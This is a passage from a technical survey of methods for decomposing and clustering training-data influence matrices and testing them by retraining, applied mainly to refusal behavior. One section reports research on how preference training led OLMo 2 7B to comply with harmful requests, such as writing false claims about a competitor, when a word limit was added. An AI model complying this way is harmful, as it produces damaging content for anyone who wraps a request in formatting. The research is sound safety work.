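On a larger audio model, the first pattern's share depended heavily on the attribution method. For the same stage of the model and the same 7,148 queries, it was 6% with LoGRA, 99% with TRAK and nearly 100% with the cosine similarity of gradients.

Removing the artifact also reversed a finding about timbre. The 300 songs that scored highest by cosine similarity were originally more alike in timbre than random songs, by 29.6 standard deviations. After Han and colleagues subtracted the first pattern, the top songs were less alike than random ones, by 7.6 standard deviations. The original result described the same group of songs, which the method retrieved for nearly every query.

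Subtracting the first pattern isn't always right, because a disposition may really have a large shared cause. Computing the table with a second attribution method helps distinguish such a cause from an artifact of the first method. It also helps to check whether the scores in each row are nearly constant across documents, as they were in the cosine-similarity case, because constant scores can't be used to identify which documents matter.

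### How many patterns to keep

Even a table of pure noise has a largest pattern, so a pattern's size has to be compared with a baseline. Parallel analysis, the classic method, shuffles the entries within each column, recomputes the singular values, and repeats this many times. It keeps the patterns larger than nearly all their shuffled counterparts.

*Selecting the number of components in PCA via random signflips* (Hong, Sheng and Dobriban, 2020) shows that shuffling can fail badly when some entries are noisier than others. Influence tables are likely to have this problem. If one prompt has a much noisier row than the rest, that row alone produces a large singular value, while shuffling spreads its noise over all the prompts and makes the baseline too low. The noisy row is then mistaken for a real pattern. Hong and colleagues instead flip the sign of each entry at random, with probability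 one half. This destroys any shared pattern but keeps every entry's size, so a noisy row stays just as noisy in the baseline. The method requires the noise to be roughly symmetric around zero.

Random sign flips also treat errors in different entries as independent, but errors in influence tables often aren't. Shared errors form patterns that can easily exceed a baseline of independent noise.

Replicates deal with this better. Neuroscientists have the same problem with recordings of many neurons, and *A data-based large-scale model for primary visual cortex* describes their solution, cross-validated PCA. Translated to influence tables, the method takes the document weights $b_j$ from the first replicate and applies them to both:

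$$\lambda_j = \sum_q \bigl(Y^{(1)} b_j\bigr)_q \bigl(Y^{(2)} b_j\bigr)_q$$

If pattern $j$ comes only from noise in the first replicate, the products are positive about as often as negative, and $\lambda_j$ is close to zero. If the pattern recurs, $\lambda_j$ measures its repeatable size. As with the tests of single entries, each replicate needs a new training seed and new replies.

A shuffled baseline can then show how far $\lambda_j$ might be from zero by chance. *Sleep reveals dynamics integrating and segregating movement and stimulus representations in V1* kept the patterns from one part of a recording and shuffled the identities of the neurons in the other part 10,000 times. For influence tables, the equivalent would be to shuffle the document labels in the second replicate.

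### Why a single pattern may have no meaning

The six-prompt table combines three simple effects: d1 and d5 affect all prompts equally, d2 separates A from B, and d3 affects only A1. None of the three SVD patterns matches one of these effects exactly. The second pattern consists mostly of d3 but also includes d1, d2 and d5, and it gives the B prompts a sizable weight although d3 has no influence on them. The effects mix because the SVD requires the patterns' prompt weights to be at right angles to each other, and "all prompts" and "A1 only" are not, since both include A1.

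Keeping too few patterns can create false reversals. With only the first pattern, d3 appears to lower refusal by 1.9 on each harmless question, although its true influence there is zero. Patterns are therefore useful for finding candidate mixed-sign documents, but each candidate needs to be checked against the table's entries.

Patterns of similar size are also hard to separate. If two singular values are equal, any rotation of their two patterns fits the table equally well, and a little noise determines which rotation the software returns. The space that the patterns span together is more stable than the individual patterns. *Hybrid dedicated and distributed coding in PMd/M1*, a study of neurons that control arm movements, similarly warns against treating single components as real activity patterns but uses the space spanned by the top few.

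### Sparse patterns: Gradient Atoms

Sparse dictionary learning describes each document with only a few patterns, which don't have to be at right angles to each other. In the six-prompt example, it could in principle keep d2 and d3 separate. In *Gradient Atoms*, Rosser (2026) applied it to the gradients of training documents, without any prompts. He used the 4-billion-parameter version of the language model Gemma 3, which he had fine-tuned with LoRA on 5,000 instructions and replies.

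The method shortens each document's gradient from 2.2 million numbers to 6,800 by keeping the 50 leading curvature directions in each of 136 modules. It divides the component along each direction by the square root of that direction's curvature, so that the directions with the highest curvature don't dominate, and scales the result to unit length. It then learns 500 new directions, called atoms, and writes each document's gradient as a combination of a few of them. A typical atom is used for about 100 documents.

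Rosser scored each atom by averaging the cosine similarity between the full gradients of the 20 documents that used it most. Only 5 of the 500 atoms scored above 0.5, and 43 scored above 0.1. The top five corresponded to short factual questions, grammar correction, yes-or-no classification, simple arithmetic and sorting into categories. The atoms grouped documents by kind of task rather than subject. Rosser regards most of the rest as noise or overly broad mixtures.

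He then added five of the atoms to the model's parameters, or subtracted them, at five strengths, and counted how often the replies to 100 questions showed the matching behavior:

| Atom | Similarity score | Before | Highest rate | Lowest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no answers | 0.65 | 39% | 51% | 0% |
| Code | 0.20 | 42% | 58% | 28% |
| Asking for missing input | 0.11 | 50% | 55% | 0% |
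| Bulleted lists | 0.10 | 33% | 94% | 0% |
| Numbered lists | 0.10 | 58% | 59% | 8% |

The increase in bulleted lists is the strongest evidence that an atom controls a specific behavior. The decreases are weaker evidence, because a large enough change in almost any direction would disrupt a model's replies, and the yes-or-no model did become incoherent at high strength. Each extreme is also the best result from ten settings. The similarity scores predicted poorly which atoms would work, since the bulleted-list atom had the largest effect but one of the lowest scores of the five.

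Because the method uses no prompts, it can find behaviors nobody thought to ask about. But it doesn't show which prompts make an atom raise a disposition and which make it lower it. Taking the dot product of a prompt's query gradient with each atom would give a first estimate of this, and a table of prompts by atoms would be much smaller than one of prompts by documents.

### Parts of the model in place of prompts

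*Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang et al., 2025) applies the same decomposition to a closely related table, which has parts of the model where an influence matrix has prompts. The work comes from singular learning theory, which studies models where many parameter settings produce the same behavior. Each entry in the table is a "susceptibility", which measures how a part of the model, such as one attention head, responds when a particular piece of text gets slightly more weight in the training data. Baker, Wang and colleagues estimate it by sampling parameters near the trained model and measuring how the loss on that text varies with the change in overall loss due to that head's parameters alone. Replacing that change in overall loss with the loss on a test example gives a Bayesian influence function, so an influence matrix is a special case of their table.

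The table was computed for a two-layer language model with 3 million parameters and 16 attention heads. The first pattern explained 95% of the variance in one layer and 99% in the other. It affected all heads about equally, so an average over heads would have captured nearly all of it. The second pattern explained only 1.8% and 0.4%, but it weighted some heads positively and others negatively, and the heads with positive weights belonged to the induction circuit, which continues repeated text. If "Prior Art" has appeared once, the circuit predicts "Art" the next time "Prior" comes up. This match between positive weights and the induction circuit held in four independently trained models. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) reports similar figures, with 95.2% for the first pattern and 2.6% for the second, which separates repeated sequences from other text.

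Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, subtract the shared response before analyzing the table, because it would otherwise dominate the analysis. They also argue that any piece of text triggers a mixture of patterns. They grouped 780,000 pieces of text by their responses in a model with 14 million parameters, rather than interpreting patterns one by one. They found 510 groups, such as sentence openings and exponents in formulas. Half of the groups matched features that sparse autoencoders, a standard interpretability tool, had found in a larger model of the same family.

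In *Patterning* (2026), Wang and Murfet tested whether they could use the second pattern to control the circuit. In theory, shifting the heads along $a_j$ requires reweighting the text in proportion to $b_j/\sigma_j$, so smaller patterns need larger changes to the data. They took the tokens (words or word fragments) at the induction end of the pattern, multiplied their training weight by 0, 1, 2 or 4, and trained four new models at each setting. At 0, the circuit almost entirely failed to form. At 2 and 4, it formed earlier and copied more strongly. Models with normal weights usually had one induction head, while those with quadruple weights often had three. The decomposition identified the repeated text without labels, though someone who already knew about the circuit could have chosen it by hand. The pattern they used held less than 2% of the variance in either layer, which shows that a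 pattern with a small share can still be important.

A second experiment used the difference between two rows directly. Wang and Murfet trained small models to recognize correctly nested brackets, using data that a model could also classify perfectly by checking whether each sequence had as many opening as closing brackets. For each training sequence, they estimated how giving it extra weight would change the complexity of the nesting solution and of the counting solution. Training tends to favor the simpler of two solutions that fit equally well, so reweighting sequences with a large gap between the two effects should influence which solution the model learns.

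Wang and Murfet trained 100 models on each version of the data and tested them on sequences where the two rules disagree. With the original data, the models followed the nesting rule on 31% of these sequences on average. Adding sequences meant to make nesting more complex cut this to 0.4%, and adding sequences meant to make counting more complex raised it to 50%. But the second set worked by making both solutions simpler, nesting more so than counting. Wang and Murfet suggest the change to the data was too large for a linear estimate. The same problem could arise when using patterns in an influence matrix to choose documents to remove.

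## Grouping prompts by the documents that influence them

The SVD gives every prompt a weight in every pattern, and one pattern can mix several effects. Clustering is cruder but easier to interpret. It puts each prompt in a single group with others that have similar influence profiles, then averages each document's scores within each group. If a document raises a behavior in one group and lowers it in another, the two effects appear as averages with opposite signs instead of cancelling in an average over all prompts.

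### From profiles to groups

Clustering needs a measure of how alike two rows are. Cosine similarity compares their directions and ignores their lengths. Pearson correlation does the same after subtracting each row's mean. Euclidean distance depends on both direction and length. The three measures give different pictures of the six-prompt refusal table, where the A prompts are dangerous requests and the B prompts are harmless questions:

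| Pair | Cosine | Correlation | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2 and A3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A1 and A2 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 9 |
| A2 and B1 | −0.76 | −0.72 | 12 |
| A1 and B1 | −0.44 | −0.30 | 15 |

A1 and B1 are the furthest apart by distance because A1's row has the largest norm. A2 and B1 are the most opposed by cosine because d2 dominates both rows and has opposite signs in them. Correlation differs from cosine here because the mean of only five entries can be far from zero. In a big table whose rows average close to zero, correlation and cosine are nearly equal.

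Cosine similarity is the best default for finding reversals because it distinguishes them from unrelated profiles more clearly than distance does. A negative value means documents tend to move the two prompts in opposite directions, and a value near zero means the profiles are unrelated.

K-means, the most common clustering algorithm, starts with $K$ provisional centers. It assigns each row to the nearest center, moves each center to the mean of its rows, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. Hierarchical clustering starts with every prompt in its own group and merges the most similar groups step by step, so the number of groups can be chosen at the end. Either method takes negligible computation for 44 prompts.

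With two groups, K-means separates the A prompts from the B prompts. Averaging within each group gives:

| | d1 | d2 | d3 | d4 | d5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 2 | 6 | 3 | 0 | −1 |
| Group B | 2 | −6 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| All prompts | 2 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | −1 |

The last step is to read the documents at the top and bottom of each group's ranking. d2 ranks first in group A and last in group B, though its overall average is zero. The group averages account for 273 of the table's 327 units of squared influence, or 83%, compared with 13% for the single average. The remaining 54 units all come from d3, whose influence of 9 on A1 is averaged down to 3 across the group. Clustering doesn't help much with specialists like d3 unless the prompt they influence has its own group.

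Top-ranked documents are only candidate causes. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee tried many attribution methods, including EK-FAC, on broad behaviors that the open language model OLMo learned in fine-tuning. For most of these behaviors, removing the documents the methods selected did no better than removing random ones.

### Clustering the profiles of images

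The idea comes from work on image classifiers. *Datamodels* grouped images using spectral clustering, which links every pair of images in a network, with stronger links between images whose profiles are more similar. The algorithm then divides the network into a chosen number of groups, keeping the total strength of links between groups as low as possible. For images with profiles $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, the link strength was $\exp(-\lVert\theta_1-\theta_2\rVert^2/2\sigma^2)$, where $\sigma$ sets how quickly it falls with the distance between profiles.

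Within each CIFAR-10 class, this method produced groups of images with shared visual features. The evidence comes mostly from displaying the tightest groups and judging them by eye. The similarity measure also barely distinguishes opposed profiles from unrelated ones, since both are far apart. Finding reversals would require going back to the cosines between the groups' average profiles.

The groups may also depend on the size of the training subsets used to estimate the profiles. *Datamodels* fitted its profiles to models trained on random subsets of the data, and clustered the profiles from subsets holding 20% of it. Small subsets often leave out whole families of similar images, so they reveal the effects of large families. Large subsets nearly always contain some members of each family, which makes any one member look unimportant, but they better isolate the few images that an unusual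 picture depends on. No single subset size gives the correct grouping, because different sizes show structure at different scales.

### InfEmbed

Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023), in *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, introduced InfEmbed, a method for finding groups of test examples that a classifier gets wrong for the same reason, which they defined as having similar influence profiles. These profiles are long, with one entry per training example, so InfEmbed clusters short vectors instead.

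The method approximates the inverse Hessian using the $D$ leading curvature directions, which form the columns of a matrix $M$, with the curvatures in a diagonal matrix $\Lambda$:

$$H^{-1} \approx M \Lambda^{-1} M^\top$$

It then turns any gradient $g$ into an "influence embedding" of $D$ numbers:

$$\mu(g) = \Lambda^{-1/2} M^\top g$$

The embedding of prompt $q$'s query gradient is $\mu_q$, and the embedding of document $i$'s gradient is $\mu_i$. Multiplying out gives $Y_{qi} \approx -\mu_q^\top \mu_i$, so each entry of the influence matrix is approximately the negative dot product of two $D$-dimensional vectors. Wang and colleagues usually used $D = 100$.

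Two prompts with similar embeddings must also have similar profiles. With the entries computed from the approximate Hessian, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\lVert Y_q - Y_r \rVert^2 = \sum_i \bigl(\mu_i^\top(\mu_q - \mu_r)\bigr)^2 \;\le\; \Bigl(\sum_i \lVert \mu_i \rVert^2\Bigr)\,\lVert \mu_q - \mu_r \rVert^2$$

The first factor on the right is the same for every pair of prompts, so k-means on the embeddings lowers an upper limit on how much the full profiles differ within groups. Prompts with distant embeddings can still have similar profiles if no document gradient lies along the difference. However, if $H$ equals the sum of $\nabla\ell_i \nabla\ell_i^\top$ over the documents, a common approximation, then $\sum_i \mu_i\mu_i^\top$ is the identity matrix and distances between embeddings equal distances between profiles.

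Computing the embeddings requires the query gradients and an estimate of the curvature, but not a pass over all the training documents. To explain a group, Wang and colleagues sum its embeddings and take the dot product of that sum with each document's embedding. They call the documents that raise the group's loss the most its "opponents".

K-means requires choosing the number of groups in advance. A second version, InfEmbed-Rule, asks for a target instead, such as at least 25 examples with an accuracy of at most 40%. Starting from the whole test set, it does one of three things with each group:

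- If the group meets the target, keep it.
- If the group is smaller than the minimum size, discard it.
- Otherwise, split it by K-means, usually into three parts, and repeat on each part.

For a disposition, the target could be a minimum number of prompts with a misalignment rate above some level.

With the 25-example target, InfEmbed-Rule found 25 groups of ImageNet images, 954 images in total, with an overall accuracy of 34.9%. One group consisted mostly of vine snakes and analog clocks, which grouping by subject would not have put together. Its strongest opponents all showed clock hands, which resemble thin snakes. However, Wang and colleagues searched for opponents among the test images for simplicity, so these particular images can't have caused the errors.

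The benchmark dcbench provides 1,235 models with deliberately planted errors. Some had too few training examples of a kind, others learned a misleading correlation, and others had wrong labels. The score is the share of the top ten examples in a discovered group that belong to the planted one. Each cell gives InfEmbed's score, then that of Domino, the previous best method:

| | Rare examples | Misleading correlation | Wrong labels |
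|---|---|---|---|
| Natural images | 0.65 / 0.40 | 0.55 / 0.45 | 0.67 / 0.60 |
| Medical images | 0.57 / 0.39 | 0.62 / 0.60 | 0.73 / 0.58 |
| Medical time series | 0.64 / 0.60 | 0.65 / 0.55 | 0.81 / 0.90 |

Domino groups examples by their content, as represented by an outside model, along with their labels and the classifier's predictions, so InfEmbed's lead in eight of the nine cells is some evidence that influence adds information beyond subject matter. On a second benchmark, SpotCheck, InfEmbed found 91% of the planted weaknesses, compared with 85% for the next best method, but its false discovery rate was higher, at 15% compared with 7%. Replacing K-means with two other clustering algorithms gave discovery rates of 92% and 89%, so the choice of algorithm mattered little there.

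Some of the groups may have a simpler explanation. If only the last layer's gradients count, the dot product of two examples' gradients is

$$(y - p)^\top (y' - p')\; x^\top x'$$

where $y$ is the true label, $p$ the predicted probabilities and $x$ the last layer's input. Examples with the same true and predicted labels therefore tend to end up together. On a collection of news stories in four categories, nine groups caught 438 of a classifier's 475 errors. One consisted of 45 business stories that the model had filed under world news, perhaps because they named countries. Sorting the errors by true and predicted category might have produced many of the same groups.

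The formula also implies that when the model is confident and right, $y - p$ is close to zero, so all such examples lie near the origin whatever their content. K-means on raw embeddings can then separate errors from correct answers by the length of the vectors alone. This helps with finding errors, but the clusters are misleading when the goal is to find shared causes.

### Language models solving the same kind of problem

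Ruis and colleagues made the most informative comparison of influence profiles in language models. They sorted questions by type beforehand, instead of running a clustering algorithm, and checked whether profiles agreed within each type.

Each model answered 80 questions, of which 40 asked for facts and 40 required step-by-step mathematics. Both the 7-billion and the 35-billion-parameter model calculated the slopes of lines. The smaller model also did two-step arithmetic, and the larger one solved linear equations. The behavior score was the log-probability of the model's own reply, including its working. Ruis and colleagues computed the Pearson correlation between the profiles of every pair of questions over all five million documents.

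Significance tests don't help with profiles this long, because even a correlation of 0.002 would be more than four standard errors from zero if the documents were independent. The study therefore added 20 control questions that looked like the originals but required neither recall nor reasoning. One question stated that the slope of a line is −22 and then asked for the slope.

In the smaller model, slope questions had an average correlation of 0.32 with each other, but only 0.05 with that control question. Factual questions averaged 0.06 among themselves in the smaller model and 0.03 in the larger. As a stricter test, Ruis and colleagues took the highest correlation between any question of a type and the comparison questions outside it. They then counted the pairs within the type that exceeded this:

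| Type of question | 7 billion parameters | 35 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 120 of 190 pairs | 138 of 190 pairs |
| Two-step arithmetic | 84 of 190 | not asked |
| Linear equations | not asked | 34 of 190 |
| Factual | 5 of 780 | 0 of 780 |

Documents often have similar influence on questions that apply the same procedure to different numbers. Consistent with this, explanations of how to calculate a slope, in code or equations, appeared among the 100 most influential documents for 16 of the 20 slope questions in the smaller model and for all 20 in the larger. The top 500 documents contained the answer for 55% of factual questions in the smaller model and 30% in the larger.

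An average over the slope questions would probably preserve much of the information in each profile, while an average over the factual questions would mostly mix unrelated profiles. The case for averaging over the linear-equation questions is less clear, because Ruis and colleagues attribute most of the correlation between those questions' profiles, which averaged 0.16, to superficial similarity.

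Formatting had a visible effect elsewhere too. Two slope replies that were identical except for their numbers had a correlation of 0.89. Another pair used the same steps and reached the same answer, but one reply had fewer line breaks, and their correlation was 0.55. The highest correlation between factual questions was 0.63, between one asking for the chemical symbol for gold and one asking for the common name of a housefly larva. Both replies were short and put the answer in quotation marks.

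Formatting can't explain every correlation, though. One pair of prompts had a correlation of 0.35 even though the replies were very different, and it came mainly from the documents that made the replies less likely. Reading only the top of each ranking would miss this kind of similarity. It would also give a one-sided view of code's influence, because code was overrepresented at both the top and the bottom of the rankings for mathematical questions.

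### Clustering prompts and training data together

Preference training teaches a model from pairs of replies, one accepted and one rejected. In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri traced a harmful behavior that appeared in OLMo 2 7B during this stage. After training, the model still refused plain harmful requests but often complied when they included a formatting instruction. For example, it never agreed to write false information about a competitor when asked plainly, but it complied 95% of the time when the prompt added a 50-word limit.

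To look for such changes without knowing them in advance, Xiao and Aranguri built a table comparing random user prompts with random training pairs. For each prompt, they subtracted the average internal activations for the earlier model's reply from those for the trained model's reply. For each training pair, they subtracted the rejected reply's activations from the accepted reply's. Each entry is the cosine similarity between a prompt's difference and a training pair's difference. It measures whether the change in behavior resembles what the pair rewarded, but doesn't estimate how the model would behave if it had been trained without the pair.

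They clustered both the rows and the columns by Ward's method, a form of hierarchical clustering that at each step merges the two groups whose merger adds least to the spread within groups. Some clusters reflected changes in formatting or longer greetings. Two consisted of harmful requests that the model had refused before the training and answered afterward. The matching training pairs rewarded compliance in one of these two clusters and refusal in the other.

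The second cluster looks paradoxical, but it probably reflects different documents influencing similar prompts in opposite directions, which is cancellation within a row, rather than mixed-sign documents. The prompts' differences in both clusters point from refusal to compliance, so training pairs that reward refusal should have negative similarity to them. Signs are also hard to compare between prompts in this table because each row is oriented toward whatever changed on that prompt, so rows about refusal and rows about greetings measure different dispositions.

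Xiao and Aranguri's retraining experiments used an average over 150 prompts known to trigger the effect of formatting instructions. Removing the 30,000 training pairs most similar to that average, out of 378,000, reduced harmful replies by 63%. Swapping the accepted and rejected replies in those pairs instead reduced them by 78%. Xiao and Aranguri don't claim that clustering alone would have uncovered the effect.

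Xiao and Aranguri compared the average with single prompts in one experiment. The replies in their training pairs came from 20 language models, and they wanted to drop the four that contributed most to the problem. They tried four rankings, including one by similarity to the average and one by each training pair's highest similarity to any of the 150 prompts. The highest-similarity ranking chose the most effective set of models to drop, which suggests that averaging had lost useful information about matches to single prompts. But this is one comparison on one behavior, and because each ranking chose a different set of four models, the amount of data removed may also have differed.

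### Groups without training documents

Prompts can also be grouped by how they respond to small changes in the model, without scoring any documents. Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025), in *The Loss Kernel*, repeatedly disturb a trained model's parameters while keeping its training loss low, and record the loss on every input. The similarity of two inputs is the covariance of their losses:

$$K(q, r) = \mathrm{Cov}_\theta\bigl[\ell_q(\theta),\, \ell_r(\theta)\bigr]$$

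If the disturbances are small and normally distributed with covariance $H^{-1}$, this is approximately $\nabla\ell_q^\top H^{-1} \nabla\ell_r$. When the behavior score is the loss, that expression is the dot product of the two inputs' influence embeddings, so the method should then find groups similar to InfEmbed's.

For a small transformer that had learned addition and division modulo 97, the prompts formed two clearly separate groups, one for each task. The tasks used different input symbols, so the groups could reflect either the calculation or the symbols. On 10,000 ImageNet pictures, similarities in influence matched a standard hierarchy of word meanings, with animals apart from objects and dogs apart from birds. Adam and colleagues removed the links between images with the same label before drawing their map, so that shared labels alone couldn't create its neighborhoods.

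Gordon and colleagues cluster susceptibilities, with pieces of text as rows and attention heads, rather than documents, as columns. They link each piece of text to its nearest neighbors and look for sets with low conductance, which is roughly the share of a set's link strength that leads outside it. The algorithm starts from a random piece of text, ranks the others by how closely they are connected to it, and cuts the ranking where conductance is lowest. It then removes the resulting cluster and repeats the process. Unlike K-means, this method can leave items ungrouped, which seems sensible when some prompts aren't similar to any others.

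The groups could separate identical symbols by their function. Asterisks used for multiplication fell into different groups from asterisks used for emphasis, while "will", "must" and "should" shared a group. An earlier study, *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), had less success at this. It sorted predictions into 400 groups by the cosine similarity of their gradients, and Gordon and colleagues note that most of these groups involved predicting the same token.

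To check that their groups weren't specific to one small model, Gordon and colleagues recomputed the links in models with 31 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The original groups still had conductance well below 1, while random sets had values near 1. Clustering from scratch on larger models gave 241 to 358 groups instead of 510, perhaps because larger models' responses are harder to measure accurately.

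### Groups that follow format, length or row norm

Kowal and colleagues found that stray words in a prompt could lead influence functions to highlight whole clusters of training data about tax or legal frameworks. Prompts grouped by their profiles could similarly share only a phrase or a layout. Comparing the groups' reply lengths, number of line breaks, use of bullet points and row norms can help detect this. If one group has mostly long replies and the other mostly short ones, length could also explain the grouping.

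Control prompts like those in the study of mathematical questions give a stronger test. For refusal, these could ask the model to repeat a refusal or an answer supplied in the prompt, in the same layout as the original prompts. If their profiles fall into the same groups as the originals, the grouping probably follows the layout. Another test is to rewrite the replies to a common length and format, recompute the rows, and check whether the groups remain.

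Differences in row norm distort the grouping mainly when the rows keep their original scale. Suppose d3's influence on A1 were 17 instead of 9. K-means on the raw rows would then put A1 in a group by itself and the other five prompts in a second group, even though d2 affects A2 and B1 in opposite ways. If every row were scaled to unit length, k-means would still separate the A prompts from the B prompts.

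Scaling a row to unit length doesn't remove its noise. If two replicates of the same prompt's row have a cosine similarity of only 0.2, then two prompts with rows this noisy and a true similarity of 0.8 will appear to have a similarity of about 0.16. Noisy prompts therefore look unrelated to everything and may end up together in a leftover group. Noise that rows share makes unrelated prompts look alike. Comparing prompt $q$ in one replicate with prompt $r$ in another avoids this second problem, provided the replicates have independent noise.

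### Groups that vanish under a new seed

A clustering algorithm set to produce three groups will do so even if the data is pure noise. Repeating the whole calculation with a new training seed and new replies shows whether the groups persist. A standard measure of agreement between two groupings is the adjusted Rand index, which counts the pairs of prompts that are together in both or apart in both, and corrects for chance. It is 1 for identical groupings and averages 0 for random ones.

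The correction makes a large difference when there are few prompts. If a second seed moved A3 into the B group, the two groupings would still agree on 10 of the 15 pairs, or 67%, but the adjusted index would be only 0.32.

Prompts can form the same groups in different models even when the documents that influence them differ. For the 36 questions that both models answered, Ruis and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.02 between a question's influence profile in one model and its profile in the other. The highest was 0.19, for a question about the capital of Belgium, to which both models gave exactly the same reply. Yet within each model, slope questions had similar profiles. The models differed in size, so this comparison doesn't show the effect of changing only the seed, but it does mean that the stability of the groups and of their top documents should be checked separately.

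### Groups no better than topics

Sorting prompts by subject requires no attribution, so influence-based groups are worth the effort only if they are better than subject-based ones. In the six-prompt example they aren't, because anyone reading the prompts would make the same split between dangerous requests and harmless questions. The table also shows that d2 affects the two kinds of prompt in opposite ways, but seeing this requires only group averages, not clustering.

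One way to compare groupings is by how much of the prompts' disagreement they capture. Disagreement here is the sum of squared deviations from each document's overall average. In the example, the group averages account for 229.5 of the 283.5 total, or 81%. A random division of $k$ prompts into $G$ groups captures $(G-1)/(k-1)$ on average, which is 20% for six prompts split into two groups but under 5% for 44 prompts split into three.

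K-means is designed to make this share large, so it has an unfair advantage over topics when both are compared on the table it was fitted to. The comparison should use a replicate that wasn't used to form the groups, with the same number of groups for each method. The three categories into which Paulo and colleagues sorted their 44 questions would make a natural baseline. If influence-based groups capture no more of the disagreement in that replicate than these categories do, the categories are the better choice. They are easier to explain, and they can be tested for reversals directly because nobody chose them by looking at the signs in the table.

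## Testing reversals by retraining, and choosing data for several groups of prompts

A mixed-sign set of documents and an inert one can both have prompt-averaged scores of zero, but retraining can tell them apart once the prompts are in groups. Removing the inert set should change nothing. Removing the mixed-sign set should lower the behavior on one group, raise it on the other and barely move the average. In the refusal example, where the A prompts are dangerous requests and the B prompts are harmless questions, the linear estimate predicts these changes in the refusal score:

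| Document removed | A prompts | B prompts | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| d2 (mixed-sign) | −6 | +6 | 0 |
| d4 (inert) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| d1 (highest average) | −2 | −2 | −2 |

### Setting up the test

Training noise would usually hide the effect of a single document, so the test removes a whole set:

1. Split each group of prompts at random into a selection half and a measurement half.
2. On the selection half, average each document's influence over the A prompts and over the B prompts. Call these averages $\bar Y_{A,i}$ and $\bar Y_{B,i}$.
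3. Set aside documents with large overall averages, which an ordinary ranking would find anyway. Rank the rest by the smaller of $\bar Y_{A,i}$ and $-\bar Y_{B,i}$, which is high only if a document has a sizable influence in both directions. Take the top few percent.
4. Retrain without these documents. For comparison, also retrain without equally many random documents, and without equally many documents with the highest average scores. Use several seeds, and the same seeds for every version of the data.
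5. Compare the behavior of the retrained models on the measurement half of each group.

Random removal shows how much the behavior changes just because there is less data. A mirror-image removal, which takes out documents that lower the behavior on A and raise it on B, should move each group in the opposite direction from the original removal. If a group moves in the same direction under both, the signs of the scores are probably wrong for at least one of the removed sets.

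Retraining gives a new measurement, so testing on the selection prompts wouldn't by itself create a false reversal. But the documents' effect might be limited to the wording of those prompts, and testing on the measurement half shows whether it extends to the rest of the group. Paulo and colleagues used a similar design for average scores, with 12 training runs per condition, and found that scores built from half of their questions worked as well as scores built from all of them.

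### How many replies the test needs

Suppose the misalignment rate is 45% in both groups, and the removal should lower it by 5 points in one and raise it by 5 points in the other. The standard approximation for comparing two rates, which Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, includes in a Python library for comparing evaluations, gives the number of replies needed per arm, meaning per version of the training data:

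$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the change. Detecting a fall to 40% takes about 1,530 replies per arm and detecting a rise to 50% takes about 1,560, so the test needs roughly 1,550 per arm in each group. With 44 prompts in two equal groups, the measurement half has 11 prompts per group. If each arm has 12 training runs, each run would then need to produce 12 replies to each prompt.

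A reversal requires a change in both groups. If the test has an 80% chance of detecting each change and the errors are independent, it will detect both only 64% of the time. Raising the chance of detecting both to 80% takes about 2,030 replies per arm in each group.

These numbers don't include variation between training runs. Suppose a group's rate varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 4 points. With 1,550 replies spread over 12 runs per arm, the chance of detecting a 5-point change in one group falls from 80% to 55%. If all the replies come from a single run per arm, the chance is 13%, and sampling more replies from those two models would hardly raise it.

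Prompts vary too. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing models question by question, which cancels differences in difficulty that the models share. In Miller's example, where success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, differences between questions account for a third of the variance in single replies. Pairing the results this way could therefore reduce the 1,550 replies by about a third.

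That saving applies to conclusions about the 11 prompts themselves. A conclusion about dangerous requests in general also depends on how much the removal's effect varies between prompts. If the effect has a standard deviation of 10 points across prompts, its average over 11 prompts has a standard error of 3 points, however many replies there are. Detecting a 5-point change would take at least 32 prompts per group.

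Rates also can't fall below zero, so if a model almost never misbehaves on the harmless group, a document could suppress misbehavior there without visibly changing the rate. Measuring the behavior score on fixed replies as well avoids this problem and removes the noise from sampling replies. If the score changed but the rate didn't, that would suggest that the attribution is right but the effect is too small to matter in practice.

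### Why the effects of single documents may not add up

Summing the scores of a set assumes that each document has the same effect whether or not the others are present. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, showed how this fails in linear regression, where exact answers are available. Let $h$ be a data point's leverage, which measures on a scale from 0 to 1 how strongly the point pulls the fitted line toward itself. If the data contain $c$ copies of the point, removing all of them changes a prediction by

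$$\frac{c\,(1-h)}{1-ch}$$

times as much as removing one. With five copies and a leverage of 0.1, the factor is 9, while adding up the single effects gives 5. As long as some copies remain, they hold the line in place. Hu and colleagues call this amplification. They also describe cancellation, where removing two points changes a prediction less than removing just one of them, even though each point has an effect in the same direction when removed alone.

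A removal test may show no effect if it removes only a few of many near-duplicates. Removing near-duplicates together and trying several set sizes is safer, because a real effect should normally grow with the number of documents removed.

Another source of error is curvature in the behavior score itself. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a second-order term to the usual sum. In the notation of the influence matrix, removing a set $S$ changes the score on prompt $q$ by approximately

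$$-\sum_{i \in S} Y_{qi} \;+\; \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i \in S}\sum_{j \in S} J_i^\top H_q\, J_j$$

Here $J_i$ is the parameter shift per unit of weight on document $i$, and $H_q$ contains the second derivatives of the behavior score on prompt $q$. The second sum grows quickly when many documents shift the parameters the same way. To test the formula, Heo and colleagues built sets of similar examples, for which plain sums work worst, and retrained six small models without them. The extra term raised the rank correlation between predicted and measured effects in all six settings, by up to 0.67.

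This matters for mixed-sign sets because their first-order effects cancel in the average, but their second-order effects may not. If the second sum adds 1 on every prompt, predicted changes of −6 and +6 become −5 and +7, and the average rises by 1. A reversal can therefore come with a small shift in the average, and seeing the two groups move in opposite directions is stronger evidence of a reversal than seeing the average stay the same.

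### Reweighting data so that no class loses

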